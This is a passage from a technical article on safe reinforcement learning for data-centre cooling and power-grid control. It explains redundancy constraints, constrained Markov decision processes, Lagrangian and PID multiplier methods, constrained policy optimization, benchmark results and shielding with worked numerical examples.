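If only the learned controller can start the spare, and sends commands every five minutes, the spare may wait 300 seconds for its command and then need another 120 to start. This delay lowers the temperature ceiling to 21.5 °C, which would cancel any saving from idling the unit. A local controller that starts the spare as soon as another unit fails avoids the wait for a command.

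The policy will tend to run exactly at this ceiling, so engineers should build allowances into the constraint. They should calculate the ceiling from the slowest start they have measured and the highest load they expect, then subtract the sensor's possible error. If the sensor can read 0.5 °C too low, the reading has to stay at or below 28.5 °C.

Maintaining redundancy can take little extra energy. In the example plant, the constraint rules out the option that uses the least energy, 32 °C with four units, and leaves 29 °C with four units as the best choice. This uses 12 kW more, or about 4% of what the plant uses at 24 °C with all five units running.

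A simpler constraint is to keep all five units running whenever they are in working order. This is a bound on a command, so a program can check it exactly, and the plant no longer depends on how fast a spare starts. Five units at 32 °C take only 3 kW more than four units at 29 °C, because idling the spare saves its 15 kW of fixed power but the three degrees of extra cooling take 12 kW. The simpler constraint looks like the better choice because idling the spare saves so little.

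### The N-1 rule in power grids

Grid operators have a similar requirement, called N-1, that the grid stay within its limits after losing any one component, such as a power line. Here N is the number of components in service, whereas in N+1 it is the number needed for cooling.

Lehna, Viebahn and colleagues (2023), in *Managing power grids through topology actions*, tested N-1 in a simulated grid where a controller can change how lines connect inside substations. For each candidate command, a program simulates the loss of each line on a list, one at a time. It records the highest load on any line as a share of that line's capacity, and picks the command with the lowest worst case:

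a* = argminₐ maxₗ ρ(a, l)

Here ρ(a, l) is the highest line loading if the controller sends command a and line l fails. The example plant needs only one such calculation, because its units are identical. A grid needs one for every line, so checking 300 commands on a grid with ten lines takes 3,000 simulations.

The test included deliberate line outages and scored controllers on a scale where doing nothing earns 0 and surviving every scenario earns 80. A rule-based controller averaged 38.4. Its average rose to 41.9 when it gave priority to commands found by the N-1 search, and to 48.9 when it also returned the grid to its original layout in quiet periods. A reinforcement-learning policy with the same additions chose commands faster, but its score of 49.1 was not significantly different.

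This policy doesn't quite show how a learned controller behaves when it must obey N-1. Of the 508 commands available to the policy, 300 came from the search and were included because they had kept the grid stable after simulated outages in other situations, so they may not be secure in the present one.

*Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) enforces part of the rule more strictly by removing from the policies' choices every layout that connects a generator or consumer to the grid by a single line, since losing that line would cut it off. Like the requirement to run five cooling units, this limits commands in a way a program can check exactly. It doesn't prevent the remaining lines from overloading.

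Other controllers check N-1 while they run. *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* (Hassouna, Holzhüter and colleagues, 2025) trained a neural network to imitate simulated expert choices, which is not reinforcement learning. A program then simulated line outages for the neural network's ten highest-ranked commands. This check raised the mean score from 43.8 to 44.4 but lowered the median from 44.0 to 43.5, so its benefit is unclear. If all ten commands would leave a line overloaded after an outage, the controller ignores outages and picks the command with the lowest present loading. *Imitation Learning for Intra-Day Power Grid Operation through Topology Actions* (2024) describes a rule-based controller with a similar fallback.

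Both controllers treat N-1 as a preference and apply it only when a line is heavily loaded (the threshold is 90% of capacity in Hassouna and colleagues' system). A grid at 85% might be unable to survive an outage, yet the controller wouldn't look for a more secure layout. A cooling controller that checked redundancy only above 30 °C would have the same flaw, because the example plant with four units running is already unsafe at 29.5 °C.

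Checking only the next step doesn't provide N-1 security either. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) tested a shield that blocked commands it predicted would overload a line, but didn't simulate further outages. After forced outages, peak line loading under an ordinary learned policy averaged 121% of capacity, and the shield reduced it only to 114%. The preprint has placeholder text where its figures belong, so its numbers may be unreliable. The result is still plausible, because a command can be harmless while all the equipment works and yet leave no spare capacity for a failure.

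### A house that must manage without the grid

The clearest test of reinforcement learning under a constraint like this is *Contingency-constrained economic dispatch with safe reinforcement learning* (Eichelbeck, Markgraf and Althoff, 2022), which simulated a much smaller system, a house with a solar panel, two batteries and a grid connection. Every minute, a policy decided how much to charge or discharge the batteries and how much power to buy or sell. It had to keep costs low while always holding enough charge for the house to run for an hour if the grid connection failed.

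Like the 29 °C ceiling, the limit on battery charge turned a possible future failure into a constraint on the present state. A program calculated which battery charges would let the house last the full hour. It worked backwards from the end of the hour, one minute at a time, using pessimistic forecasts of solar power and demand.

They then trained two policies. For one of them, a program replaced any command that would leave this set with the nearest command that wouldn't. The other policy only paid a penalty in proportion to the missing charge, so it tests the idea of penalizing lost margin directly instead of waiting for failures. The researchers also ran the first policy with the protection for grid failures switched off. Over 50 simulated days, the results were:

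| Policy | Largest shortfall in stored energy | Daily cost compared with the penalty policy |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for missing charge | 0.67 kWh | – |
| Constraint enforced in training and operation | none, within rounding error | 7.3% higher |
| Constraint enforced in training only | 0.40 kWh | 6.2% higher |

The policy trained with a penalty still broke the constraint after its training had settled. The comparison used only one penalty weight, so a heavier one might have worked better. Enforcing the constraint only during training wasn't enough either, because shortfalls appeared once that protection was off.

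Every battery stayed within its ordinary limits under all three arrangements. Checking only those limits would have revealed no problem, even when the house lacked the energy to run for an hour on its own. A cooling plant at 32 °C with four units running would pass the same kind of check. The study covers one simulated house, and its guarantee holds only if the real solar power and demand stay within the forecast bounds.

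A policy can also hold too much in reserve. *Reinforcement learning on the EPRI AI-ccelerating Unit Commitment benchmark* (2026) examines this problem, called over-commitment, on a system of 51 generators where many on/off decisions together satisfy a constraint that carries a heavy penalty if violated. One possible cause is the random variation that policies add to their commands in order to explore. If exploration gives every running unit in the example plant a 5% chance of being off at any step, the plant is short of capacity in 19% of steps when four units are meant to be running, but in only 2.3% when five are.

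A policy could therefore learn to run the fifth unit to protect against its own exploratory actions. That is safer than idling the unit, but it doesn't prove that the policy has learned the value of a spare. Once exploration stops, the policy no longer has that reason to run the unit, and further training could teach it to idle the unit.

### Errors in the specification

Luo and colleagues found that facility managers could easily say whether a particular situation broke a limit, but struggled to list all the limits in advance. The managers had never had to write them down so precisely. Omissions matter more when the controller is rewarded for saving energy, because it may use up any margin missing from the list.

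Lists of failures can have gaps too. Hassouna and colleagues left one line out of their N-1 check because its loss always led to a cascade of failures within three steps. Leaving it out let the check distinguish between commands, but the check then missed the line whose loss was worst. For a cooling plant, the most likely gap is equipment that several units share. If two of the five units in the example plant depend on the same power supply, one fault can remove 500 kW of cooling. The three remaining units are then 250 kW short, and there's no spare to start. The constraint should therefore cover the loss of any one power supply, pipe or control cabinet, as well as any one unit.

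A limit can also have no effect if its units don't match the sensor's. When Luo and colleagues checked their data, they found sensors that used different units from the constants in the constraints. If a program compares a water temperature in degrees Celsius with an upper limit of 45 meant in Fahrenheit, water at 20 °C passes, although it is about 13 °C too warm.

Limits can also conflict with one another. At some steps, Luo and colleagues' constraints left the controller with no permitted command, and the team had to find out which ones were incompatible. In the example plant, a rule that a stopped unit must stay off for two hours would conflict with the need to start it within two minutes of a failure. Engineers have to rank the two in the specification, most sensibly by suspending the two-hour rule in an emergency. Handing control to a fallback controller keeps the plant running but doesn't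 establish which limit takes priority. Engineers can look for such conflicts before the controller goes live by checking past operating records for moments when no command would have satisfied every limit.

Some of the limits were too tight. Luo and colleagues noticed that the rule-based program sometimes took actions their controller wasn't allowed to take, and that both controllers were breaking certain limits. They worked with Trane, the company that supplied the building controls, to relax the limits. This makes sense when breaking a limit has visible effects, such as uncomfortable rooms. If the rule-based program has broken such a limit for years without complaints, the limit was probably too strict.

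The same reasoning fails for redundancy. Suppose the example plant's old program ran four units with the air above 29 °C for 5% of the time. With about four unit failures a year, the room would overheat once every five years on average, and about 82% of years would have no incident. Operators could easily conclude that the 29 °C ceiling was unnecessary. A year without an incident is weak evidence for that, so they need to repeat the calculation with measured start times and loads before relaxing the ceiling.

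### From limits to a cost for training

For training, engineers also have to express each limit as a number. The simplest constraint cost is 1 at any step that breaks the limit and 0 at every other step. A graded cost gives the policy more information. For the example plant, it could be the number of degrees by which the air would exceed 32 °C after a failure:

c = max(0, T + 120 × D / 10,000 − 32)

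When four units are running and the room is at 31 °C, the constraint cost is 2. Cooling the room lowers it, and running the fifth unit brings it to zero.

Many training methods put a budget on the total cost over an episode. *RL2Grid* (2025), a set of test problems for grid control, uses this form for limits that apply at every instant, such as the requirement to meet all demand, and sets the budget to zero. If no step can have a negative cost, a total of exactly zero means no step broke the limit. Su and colleagues consider such totals much better than no constraints, but warn that they may not capture every safety requirement. Training also relies on estimates of the expected total, which can be near zero even when rare violations occur.

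## Training a policy under constraints

Once every limit has a constraint cost, training has two totals to track: the reward, which it should raise, and the cost, which it should hold under a budget. The usual form of this problem is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which Eitan Altman set out in a book in 1999. It adds a constraint cost c(s, a) and a budget d to the ordinary Markov decision process (S, A, P, r, γ). Training then looks for the policy π that solves

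maximise J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

subject to J_C(π) = E[ c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … ] ≤ d

A plant with several limits has a separate cost and budget for each. The expected reward and expected costs are averages over everything that could happen under the policy, so a policy can stay within a budget on average and still exceed it on some days.

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) note in *Constrained Policy Optimization* that linear programming can find the best policy if a problem has finitely many states and engineers know all its probabilities. A plant with dozens of continuous sensor readings has far too many possible states for this method, so training improves a neural network in small steps instead.

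### A learned price for violations

The Lagrangian method moves the constraint into the objective by charging a price λ, the Lagrange multiplier, for each unit of constraint cost:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ( J_C(π) − d )

Each round of training begins by running the current policy, usually in a simulator, to estimate J and J_C. Let θ stand for the adjustable numbers in the neural network. The program changes them in the direction that raises the reward minus the priced cost:

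θ ← θ + η( ∇J − λ∇J_C )

It then adjusts the price:

λ ← max( 0, λ + K( J_C − d ) )

Here η and K set the sizes of the two steps. If the constraint cost is above its limit, the penalty weight rises, and the next policy update puts more emphasis on avoiding violations. If the constraint cost is below its limit, the penalty weight falls.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier as a learned penalty for violating the constraint. In the example plant, one degree of cooling takes 4 kW, so the right penalty is 4 kW per degree. Engineers who use a fixed penalty have to guess this number, and a wrong guess can lead to a poor policy. For a simulated four-legged robot, Achiam and colleagues found that a penalty weight of 1 led to very large constraint violations, while policies trained with a weight of 5 never learned to earn any reward.

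The best constraint multiplier also depends on how tight the limit is. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) chooses among existing controllers instead of training a new one. In one test, it limited their average overshoot of a target. As the limit fell from 2 cm to 0.5 cm, the best multiplier rose from 0.11 to 6.04. Each further tightening of a limit therefore tends to reduce reward by more than the last.

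The grid benchmark RL2Grid sets the budget to zero, which causes a separate problem. If no step can have a negative cost, the total cost can never fall below the budget, so the update can raise the penalty weight but never lower it. A few bad rounds early on then leave the weight too high for the rest of training. This may not change which policy is best, but it can make the agent too cautious to find that policy.

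### Why the price and the policy oscillate

The penalty rises only after violations have happened, and the policy needs several rounds to respond to each change. A calculation with illustrative numbers shows the effect of this delay. Suppose the example plant runs four units, and let the constraint cost be the number of degrees above 32 °C that the air would reach after a failure. The budget is an average of 1 °C, which is too lax for a real plant but makes the swings easy to see. Each degree of warming saves 4 kW. In each round, the policy warms the room by a quarter of a degree for every kilowatt by which this saving exceeds the penalty per degree. The penalty rises by 1 for each degree over budget.

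Training starts with both the constraint cost and the Lagrange multiplier at zero. The cost exceeds its budget in round 2 and peaks at 3.1 °C in round 4. By then the multiplier is 4.8, already above the right value, but it keeps rising while the cost is over budget and reaches 8.1 in round 7. The high multiplier drives the cost down to zero by round 9, and the cost stays there until the multiplier has dropped below 4. The cost then climbs again and keeps swinging between about 0 and 2 °C.

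Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, explain this oscillation in terms of control engineering. The multiplier update is an integral controller because it adds up past errors. When badly tuned, such a controller lags a quarter of a cycle behind the quantity it controls. The same lag appears in the calculation, where the multiplier peaks just as the constraint cost falls back to its limit.

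Setting the multiplier λ to its exact best response to the current policy doesn't solve the problem. Because the Lagrangian is linear in λ, that response is zero if the policy is under budget and the highest permitted value if it is over. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call this a bang-bang response and propose a different objective that avoids it but requires a short numerical search in each update.

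Stooke and colleagues kept the simple update and added two terms, which together make a PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller of the kind common in industrial plants:

λ = max( 0, K_P( J_C − d ) + K_I · I + K_D · max( 0, J_C − J_C,previous ) )

I is the running sum of J_C − d, with a floor at zero. The proportional term responds immediately to the size of the excess. The derivative term responds to a rising cost, even under budget. With a proportional term of K_P = 2 added to the calculation for the example plant, the cost peaks at 2.25 °C and stays within 0.15 °C of the budget from round 7 onwards.

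In Safety Gym, an older benchmark of simulated robots, Stooke and colleagues saw oscillation or overshoot in most tasks under the plain Lagrangian method. A faster integral term removed these, but the penalty weight then jumped between extremes and the policy earned less reward. Adding a proportional term reduced the violations and kept the reward high.

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) had less success with PID. In *Saute RL*, they found no significant difference between the PID and plain versions on their tasks, despite a lot of tuning. Oscillation was still an open problem in 2026. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it a broadly recognised challenge, and *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes a more elaborate controller that also estimates disturbances to the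 cost, but reports results only from simulation.

### Constrained policy optimization

A Lagrangian method aims to meet the budget by the end of training. The proofs that it will do so assume that the price changes more slowly than the policy, which, as Stooke and colleagues point out, may mean many violating policies along the way. Constrained policy optimization (CPO), the method of Achiam and colleagues, tries to keep every intermediate policy close to the budget as well. To move from the current policy π_k to the next, it solves a small problem:

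maximise E[ A(s, a) ]

subject to J_C(π_k) + E[ A_C(s, a) ] / (1 − γ) ≤ d

and D(π, π_k) ≤ δ

The advantage A(s, a) is the extra reward expected from command a in state s, compared with what the current policy usually does there, and A_C is the same quantity for the constraint cost. D measures how much the new policy's command probabilities differ from the old policy's. Policies within distance δ of the old one form the trust region, where data gathered under the old policy are still a reasonable guide to the new one.

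Solving this exactly is impractical for a large network, so the program replaces the curves with straight lines. With b as the slope of the cost and Δθ as the change in the network, the constraint becomes

J_C(π_k) − d + b · Δθ ≤ 0

If the current cost is 0.8 and the budget is 1, the step may raise the estimated cost by at most 0.2. The program picks the step with the largest estimated gain in reward that meets this limit and stays in the trust region. It computes a new multiplier for each step, so the multiplier can't lag behind the policy.

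Sometimes the cost is so far over budget that no step inside the trust region can bring it back within budget. The program then takes a recovery step, which ignores the reward and reduces the cost as fast as the trust region allows. After either kind of step, the program checks the result against its sampled data and shortens the step until the estimates meet the constraints. *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (2020) instead describes a method that first takes a step to raise the reward, then moves to the nearest policy that meets the constraint.

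Achiam and colleagues proved a limit on how far one update can exceed the budget:

J_C(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γε / (1 − γ)²

Here ε is the largest expected cost advantage of the new policy in any state. For example, let γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, with a cost of 1 for each step above the temperature limit. A budget of 1% of steps is then d = 0.01 / (1 − 0.99) = 1, and the right-hand side is 141. A policy that broke the limit at every step would have a total cost of only 100, so the bound does not exclude any policy. Reducing the possible excess to 1 would require a δ of about 0.0000005, and training would make almost no progress. *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024), a related method, also uses a trust region in place of its theoretical coefficients, which often make the steps very small.

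*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) correctly describes CPO as bounding the worst-case constraint violation at each update. However, the bound is on the new policy's average cost, and the cost on a particular day can be much higher. The bound also assumes an exact solution, which the straight-line version only approximates. To allow for this, Achiam and colleagues added the estimated probability of entering an unsafe state within a fixed time to the cost as a safety factor. In their experiments with simulated robots, CPO kept the cost close to its limit throughout training, while a Lagrangian method sometimes overshot. In a later Safety Gym comparison, which Stooke and colleagues cite, simple Lagrangian methods did as well as CPO or better.

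### What an average budget allows

Suppose the budget for the example plant allows 1% of five-minute steps to exceed 32 °C, averaged over many days. That is 2.88 steps a day, or about 14 minutes. A policy could meet this budget by overheating the room for 14 minutes every day, or by keeping it cool for 99 days and leaving it too warm for all of the hundredth. The CMDP constraint does not distinguish between these, although an operator might tolerate the short daily excess but not a full day above the limit.

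Discounting can distort the budget further. With γ = 0.99, a violation in the last step of the day counts only about 6% as much as one in the first, so a policy could meet a discounted budget by moving its violations to the evening. *ACPO* (2023) avoids this by constraining the long-run average cost, which is closer to a rule that limits violations to 1% of steps.

Like a penalty, an average budget gives no value to the spare unit if training includes only days without failures. If a violation counts only when the air is above 32 °C, a policy that runs at 32 °C with the spare idle has no violations on those days. The multiplier then falls to zero, and training never discourages the policy.

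Simulating failures at their real frequency may not be enough. With four units running, about 1.1% of days include a failure. The air would then rise to 35 °C, and since the four units left running after the spare starts can only just carry the load, it would stay there until the load fell. Even if that took twelve hours, or 144 steps, the average would be

0.011 × 144 ≈ 1.6 steps a day

This is just over half the budget, so the policy can leave the spare idle, let the room overheat after every failure and still meet the constraint.

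A graded cost that measures lost margin avoids this problem. Under the same policy, the cost is 3 at every step, or 864 a day, even when no failure is simulated. A small budget therefore forces the policy to cool the room or run the fifth unit.

### Stricter kinds of constraint

Su and colleagues also describe chance constraints, which set a minimum probability ζ that the total cost stays within budget:

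P( c₀ + c₁ + c₂ + … ≤ d ) ≥ ζ

A tail-risk constraint limits the average cost of the worst cases, such as the worst 1% of days. This average is the conditional value at risk, and *TRC* (2023) adapts the trust-region approach to it. The two policies that met the average budget fare differently under these rules:

| Constraint (illustrative) | Too warm for 14 minutes every day | Too warm for one whole day in 100 |
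|---|---|---|
| On average, at most 1% of steps too warm | meets it | meets it |
| At least a 99% chance of a day with no violation | breaks it | meets it |
| At most 10 steps too warm, averaged over the worst 1% of days | meets it | breaks it |
| At most 3 steps too warm on any day | meets it | breaks it |
| No step too warm | breaks it | breaks it |

A chance constraint that must hold on 99% of days doesn't limit how bad the other 1% can be. A tail-risk constraint does, but it needs a lot of data, because a 50-day training run contains on average only half a day from the worst 1%.

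An average cost can obscure much higher costs in individual episodes. When Sootla and colleagues compared methods on a task with a simulated car, CPO's cost averaged 16.75 per episode during training, but one episode in ten had a cost of 53 or more. The PID Lagrangian method had a lower average, 13.72, but its worst 1% of episodes each had a cost of at least 83, the highest such figure of any method compared.

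Sauté adds the remaining cost budget to what the policy observes. The policy can then act differently when little of the budget is left, which it couldn't do from the plant's sensor readings alone. In the car task, Sauté averaged a cost of 0.22, with no cost in at least 99% of episodes, and earned slightly less reward than CPO.

*Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) updates the budget during operation by a formula. With H steps in the episode, t of them over and a cost of C so far, the policy must keep its expected future cost below

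(d − C) / (H − t) × (1 − γ^(H−t)) / (1 − γ)

The first factor divides the remaining budget evenly over the remaining steps, and the second converts the result to a discounted total. In the example plant, the day starts with a budget of 2.88 violating steps out of 288, or 0.01 per step. After 100 steps with one violation, 1.88 remain for 188 steps, which is still 0.01 per step. With two violations in those 100 steps, the allowance would be less than half of that, and the policy would have to violate the constraint less often until midnight.

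Limits that apply at every step are the hardest to train for. A single multiplier penalizes violations equally in all states, but these limits need a large penalty in some states and none in others. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* therefore trains a second network to set a multiplier for each state. It reports that this network can wrongly penalize safe states near dangerous ones, and that it worsens the oscillation unless the method damps it. *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* aims instead to satisfy limits at every step with high probability.

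Su and colleagues classify Lagrangian methods as soft because these methods encourage a policy to meet its constraints but do not guarantee that it will. Most limits in a power grid, however, have to hold at every instant.

### Staying close to a trusted controller

Many plants already have a controller that operators trust. Yang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Anytime-Competitive Reinforcement Learning with Policy Prior*, use data-centre cooling as a motivating case, because its rule-based programs have long kept rooms at safe temperatures. Their method compares the learned policy's running cost with what the trusted one would have incurred. At every step h of every episode, the total so far must satisfy

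J_h ≤ (1 + κ) J_h† + hb

where J_h† is the trusted policy's total and κ and b set the slack. Yang and colleagues call this an anytime-competitive constraint. It has to hold on the worst day as well as on average.

The difficulty is that nobody can observe J_h†, because the trusted policy isn't in control. Yang and colleagues bound it with assumptions about the plant. A small change in the state or the command may change the cost and the next state only by a limited amount, and under the trusted policy the effects of a disturbance must stay within known limits. The extra cost then depends on how far the learned commands differ from the trusted ones, so a program can enforce the constraint by limiting that distance:

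Γ_h × | a_h − a_h† | ≤ D_h

a_h† is the command the trusted policy would send in the current state, and Γ_h is the most that one unit of difference from that command could add to present and future costs. D_h is an allowance that grows with each step and shrinks as the learned policy uses it. If the learned command is too far from a_h†, the program replaces it with the nearest command within the limit.

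In the example plant, if the trusted controller never exceeds the temperature limit and b is zero, the allowance is also zero. The learned policy then has to copy the trusted one exactly, which saves no energy. If b is 0.01 °C per step, the allowance reaches 2.88 °C by the end of the day. The method puts a hard limit only on the running total, so a policy that had used none of this allowance could exceed the temperature limit by 2.88 °C in the last step and still satisfy the constraint.

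Yang and colleagues tested the method on scheduling computing jobs in a data centre, where the constraint cost measured the service quality lost to unfinished work. They compared it with a policy trained under an average constraint, which met its average budget but broke the anytime limit in 27.5% of cases with κ = 2 and in 58.6% with κ = 6. Violations were more frequent with κ = 6 even though a larger κ loosens the anytime limit, probably because the average budget was looser too and the policy used it.

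The anytime method had no violations, even when an untrained network with random settings supplied the commands, so the protection came from the correction rather than from learning. The untrained network did earn far less reward. Policies trained with the correction on earned more than policies that had it added after training. Yang and colleagues did not test the method on cooling, and their guarantee depends on correct values for the plant's sensitivity. Overestimating the sensitivity is safe but leaves less room to save energy.

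### How well the methods keep to their budgets

Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) provide the most informative recent comparison in their benchmark, *CRAX*. They gave simulated robots eight tasks, such as walking under a low ceiling, at three levels of difficulty, and trained each method ten times on each of the 24 combinations. They counted a method as safe if its final policies averaged a cost below 25 per episode. Most of the methods build on proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used training algorithm that limits the size of each policy update.

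| Method | How it treats the budget | Within budget, out of 24 | Safe with the highest reward, out of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | learned price | 23 | 2 |
| FOCOPS | trust region | 20 | 6 |
| PPO-PID | price with PID control | 19 | 1 |
| P3O | penalty that grows after violations | 17 | 8 |
| CRPO | alternates between raising reward and cutting cost | 14 | 3 |
| PPO-Cost | fixed penalty | 12 | 1 |
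| PPO-Sauté | remaining budget in the state | 6 | 1 |
| PPO | ignores it | 3 | 2 |

Training with a learned penalty weight kept the policy within its budget almost twice as often as training with a fixed penalty, but it also reduced reward. The plain Lagrangian method was the safest but seldom earned the highest reward. Tomilin and colleagues found that lowering its budget from 25 to 15 reduced the reward by more than raising the budget from 25 to 35 increased it.

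Sauté did far worse here than in the tests by Sootla and colleagues, and on most tasks it behaved much like an unconstrained policy. Different tasks or a different implementation could explain the gap. Engineers should be wary of relying only on results from a method's inventors.

The success rates probably make all the methods look somewhat better than they are. In two of the eight tasks at the easiest level, even ordinary PPO stayed within budget, so the constraint had no effect. Results also varied a lot between training runs. With two runs, the margin of error on a final score was about 90% of the average, and with five it was still 22%. An operator installs one trained policy, which may be much worse than the average of ten, so that policy needs its own tests.

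Other results from 2026 are similar. Yu and colleagues report that their method met its average cost budget in all six test settings. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* includes a test closer to cooling, which limits thermal discomfort in kelvin-hours per day. One kelvin-hour is an hour spent one degree outside the comfortable range. Ignoring the limit led to about 34.9 kelvin-hours a day, while all three constrained runs were within 2% of their budgets after 20,000 rounds. All of these budgets are averages, and the tests used the same conditions as the training, so the results are weak evidence of how the methods would handle hard limits or an unusually hot summer.

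### Violations during training

A policy that meets its cost budget at the end of training may have exceeded it many times before then. Tomilin and colleagues measured this for four methods at the easiest level by averaging the excess cost over all of training. P3O learned fastest and generally violated the budget most. In a task where a humanoid robot had to stay below a speed limit, P3O's average excess was larger than the budget itself, although the finished policy complied. Stooke and colleagues designed PID control to reduce violations during training, and it led to fewer than the plain Lagrangian method in every task where either had any. In two tasks every method exceeded the budget noticeably, because the robot first had to discover which actions were unsafe.

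For a cooling plant, most of these violations would have to happen in a simulator, because each run in the benchmark took 500 million steps. At five minutes a step, that would take a real plant more than 4,700 years. Overheating a simulated room does no harm, but violations matter if the policy keeps learning after installation, as Luo and colleagues' controller did.

Engineers could train a policy for energy alone and add the constraints afterwards. Tomilin and colleagues tried the equivalent with their robots, using half of the training steps for each stage, and the results were mixed. It helped in a task that involved stepping around hazards. In another task, where a robot arm had to reach a target, only one of the four constrained methods they measured, FOCOPS, stayed within the constraint limit after the switch. The other three would need a closer look before anyone relied on this approach.

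### Planning ahead without a model

The best reason to train under constraints is that the policy can learn to act before a limit becomes a problem. Suppose the example plant has four units running and its heat load rises from 900 to 1,000 kW at noon. Before noon, the plant can survive a failure with air as warm as 30.2 °C. At noon this limit drops to 29 °C, and the four units can only just carry the load, so they have no spare capacity to lower the room's temperature. A check of only the present step would accept 30.2 °C until noon, when the plant would already be in violation.

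Cooling the room by 1.2 °C beforehand takes the four units about two minutes at the lower load. A policy trained under a CMDP can learn to do this because the constraint cost of a command includes the violations it leads to later. To anticipate the rise, the policy needs an observation such as the time of day or a forecast of the load. Su and colleagues use cumulative constraints for a similar reason, to discourage short-sighted decisions. The ability to account for later violations would also help with the two-hour rule on chillers in Luo and colleagues' system.

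A trained policy also needs no model of the plant during operation. It turns sensor readings into a command in a single pass through its network, without scoring candidate commands. This makes it fast and easy to install on modest hardware. But the multiplier and the constraint cost are used only in training, so neither is used to check the commands the policy later sends to the plant.

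## Building a shield from a finite model of the plant

While the policy runs, a shield can check each command against a safe set. This set contains every state from which some sequence of commands keeps the plant within its limits under any modelled disturbances. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, showed how to compute this set before training from a written rule and a simplified model of the plant with finitely many states.

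One of their examples is close to a cooling plant. A policy has to find an energy-efficient way to fill a hot-water tank. The heater's energy use depends on the water level, but the policy is not given this relationship. The tank holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second while the valve is open, and up to 1 litre flows out. To limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds.

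### From a written rule to a safe set

Engineers begin by writing the rule in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. G means "at every step" and X means "at the next step". Most of the tank's rule is

G( level > 0 ) ∧ G( level < 100 ) ∧ G( (open ∧ X close) → XX close ∧ XXX close )

The last part means that if the valve is open now and closed at the next step, it must stay closed for two more steps. A similar part covers opening. The method handles only safety rules, which, if broken, are broken at a definite moment in a run. For example, "The air never exceeds 32 °C" is a safety rule, but "The room eventually cools down" is not, because no finite record can prove it false.

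A program then turns the rule into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that changes state after each step. The automaton tracks what the rule depends on, such as how long ago the valve closed, and enters an error state as soon as a run breaks the rule.

The engineers also need a model of the plant, which Alshiekh and colleagues call an abstraction. It lists what could happen after each command but gives no probabilities. For example, if the valve is open for a second, the water level may rise by 0 to 2 litres. The model must include everything the plant can do, but it may also include behaviour that the real plant never shows.

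Combining the automaton with the model gives a game between the controller and its environment. Each game state pairs an automaton state with a model state, and the tank's game has 602 states. On each turn, the environment makes a move that the model allows, such as a failure, and the controller responds with a command. The controller loses if the game reaches the error state.

To solve the game, a program starts with W₀, the set of all states in which the rule is still unbroken, and removes states in rounds:

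W₍ₖ₊₁₎ = { g in Wₖ : for every disturbance, some command leads to a state in Wₖ }

The program stops when a round removes nothing, which has to happen eventually because the number of states is finite. The remaining states are the safe set W, and the shield allows exactly the commands that lead to a state in W. In the tank example, the shield blocks the command to open the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because the valve has to stay open for three seconds once opened, and as much as 6 litres could come in before it closes.

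### A shield for the example plant

The example plant is small enough to solve by hand. The rule is G( T ≤ 32 ), and each step lasts 60 seconds. When the plant is one unit short, the room warms by 1.5 °C per step, so the model uses temperature bands 1.5 °C wide. The heat load stays at 1,000 kW, and an idle unit delivers cooling two steps after the start command.

The disturbance can stop a running unit only once, at the start of any step, and the failed unit doesn't come back. The policy observes the failure before it sends its next command. It can start or stop a unit, with at most one idle at a time, and it can hold the temperature or let the room warm by one band. With five units running, it can also cool the room by one band.

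This gives six arrangements of the units and four temperature bands, or 24 states. The table shows which of them the iteration removes, and in which round:

| Units (illustrative) | Up to 27.5 °C | 27.5–29 °C | 29–30.5 °C | 30.5–32 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five running | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| Four running, fifth one step from ready | safe | safe | safe | round 1 |
| Four running, fifth idle | safe | safe | round 2 | round 1 |
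| After a failure: four running | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| After a failure: three running, spare one step from ready | safe | safe | safe | round 1 |
| After a failure: three running, spare idle | safe | safe | round 2 | round 1 |

Round 1 removes four states in the warmest band. In each, the plant is a unit short, or would be after one failure, and another minute of warming takes the air past 32 °C. Round 2 removes the two states with an idle spare between 29 and 30.5 °C, because a minute later the plant could be in a state that round 1 removed. Round 3 removes nothing, so 18 safe states remain.

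The shield then treats a command to stop a unit as follows:

| Air temperature (illustrative) | Stop one of five running units | Stop one of the four left after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 27.5 °C | allowed | allowed |
| 27.5–29 °C | allowed if the room gets no warmer | refused |
| 29–30.5 °C | refused | refused |
| 30.5–32 °C | refused | refused |

The middle column matches the 29 °C ceiling derived by hand from the plant's heat balance. The iteration also produces an exception that the formula does not include. Once the fifth unit has been starting for one minute, the air may be as warm as 30.5 °C, because a failure would then leave the room short of cooling for only one more minute.

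In the last column, the shield allows the controller to stop a unit in a cool room even when only four are left. Nobody would want to do this, but it doesn't make a violation unavoidable. The room warms by one band, the shield then allows only the command to start the unit again, and the air reaches at most 32 °C by the time the unit is ready. A shield of this kind blocks a command only if a violation could become unavoidable afterwards, so it allows many bad commands. Engineers who want a larger margin have to write it into the rule.

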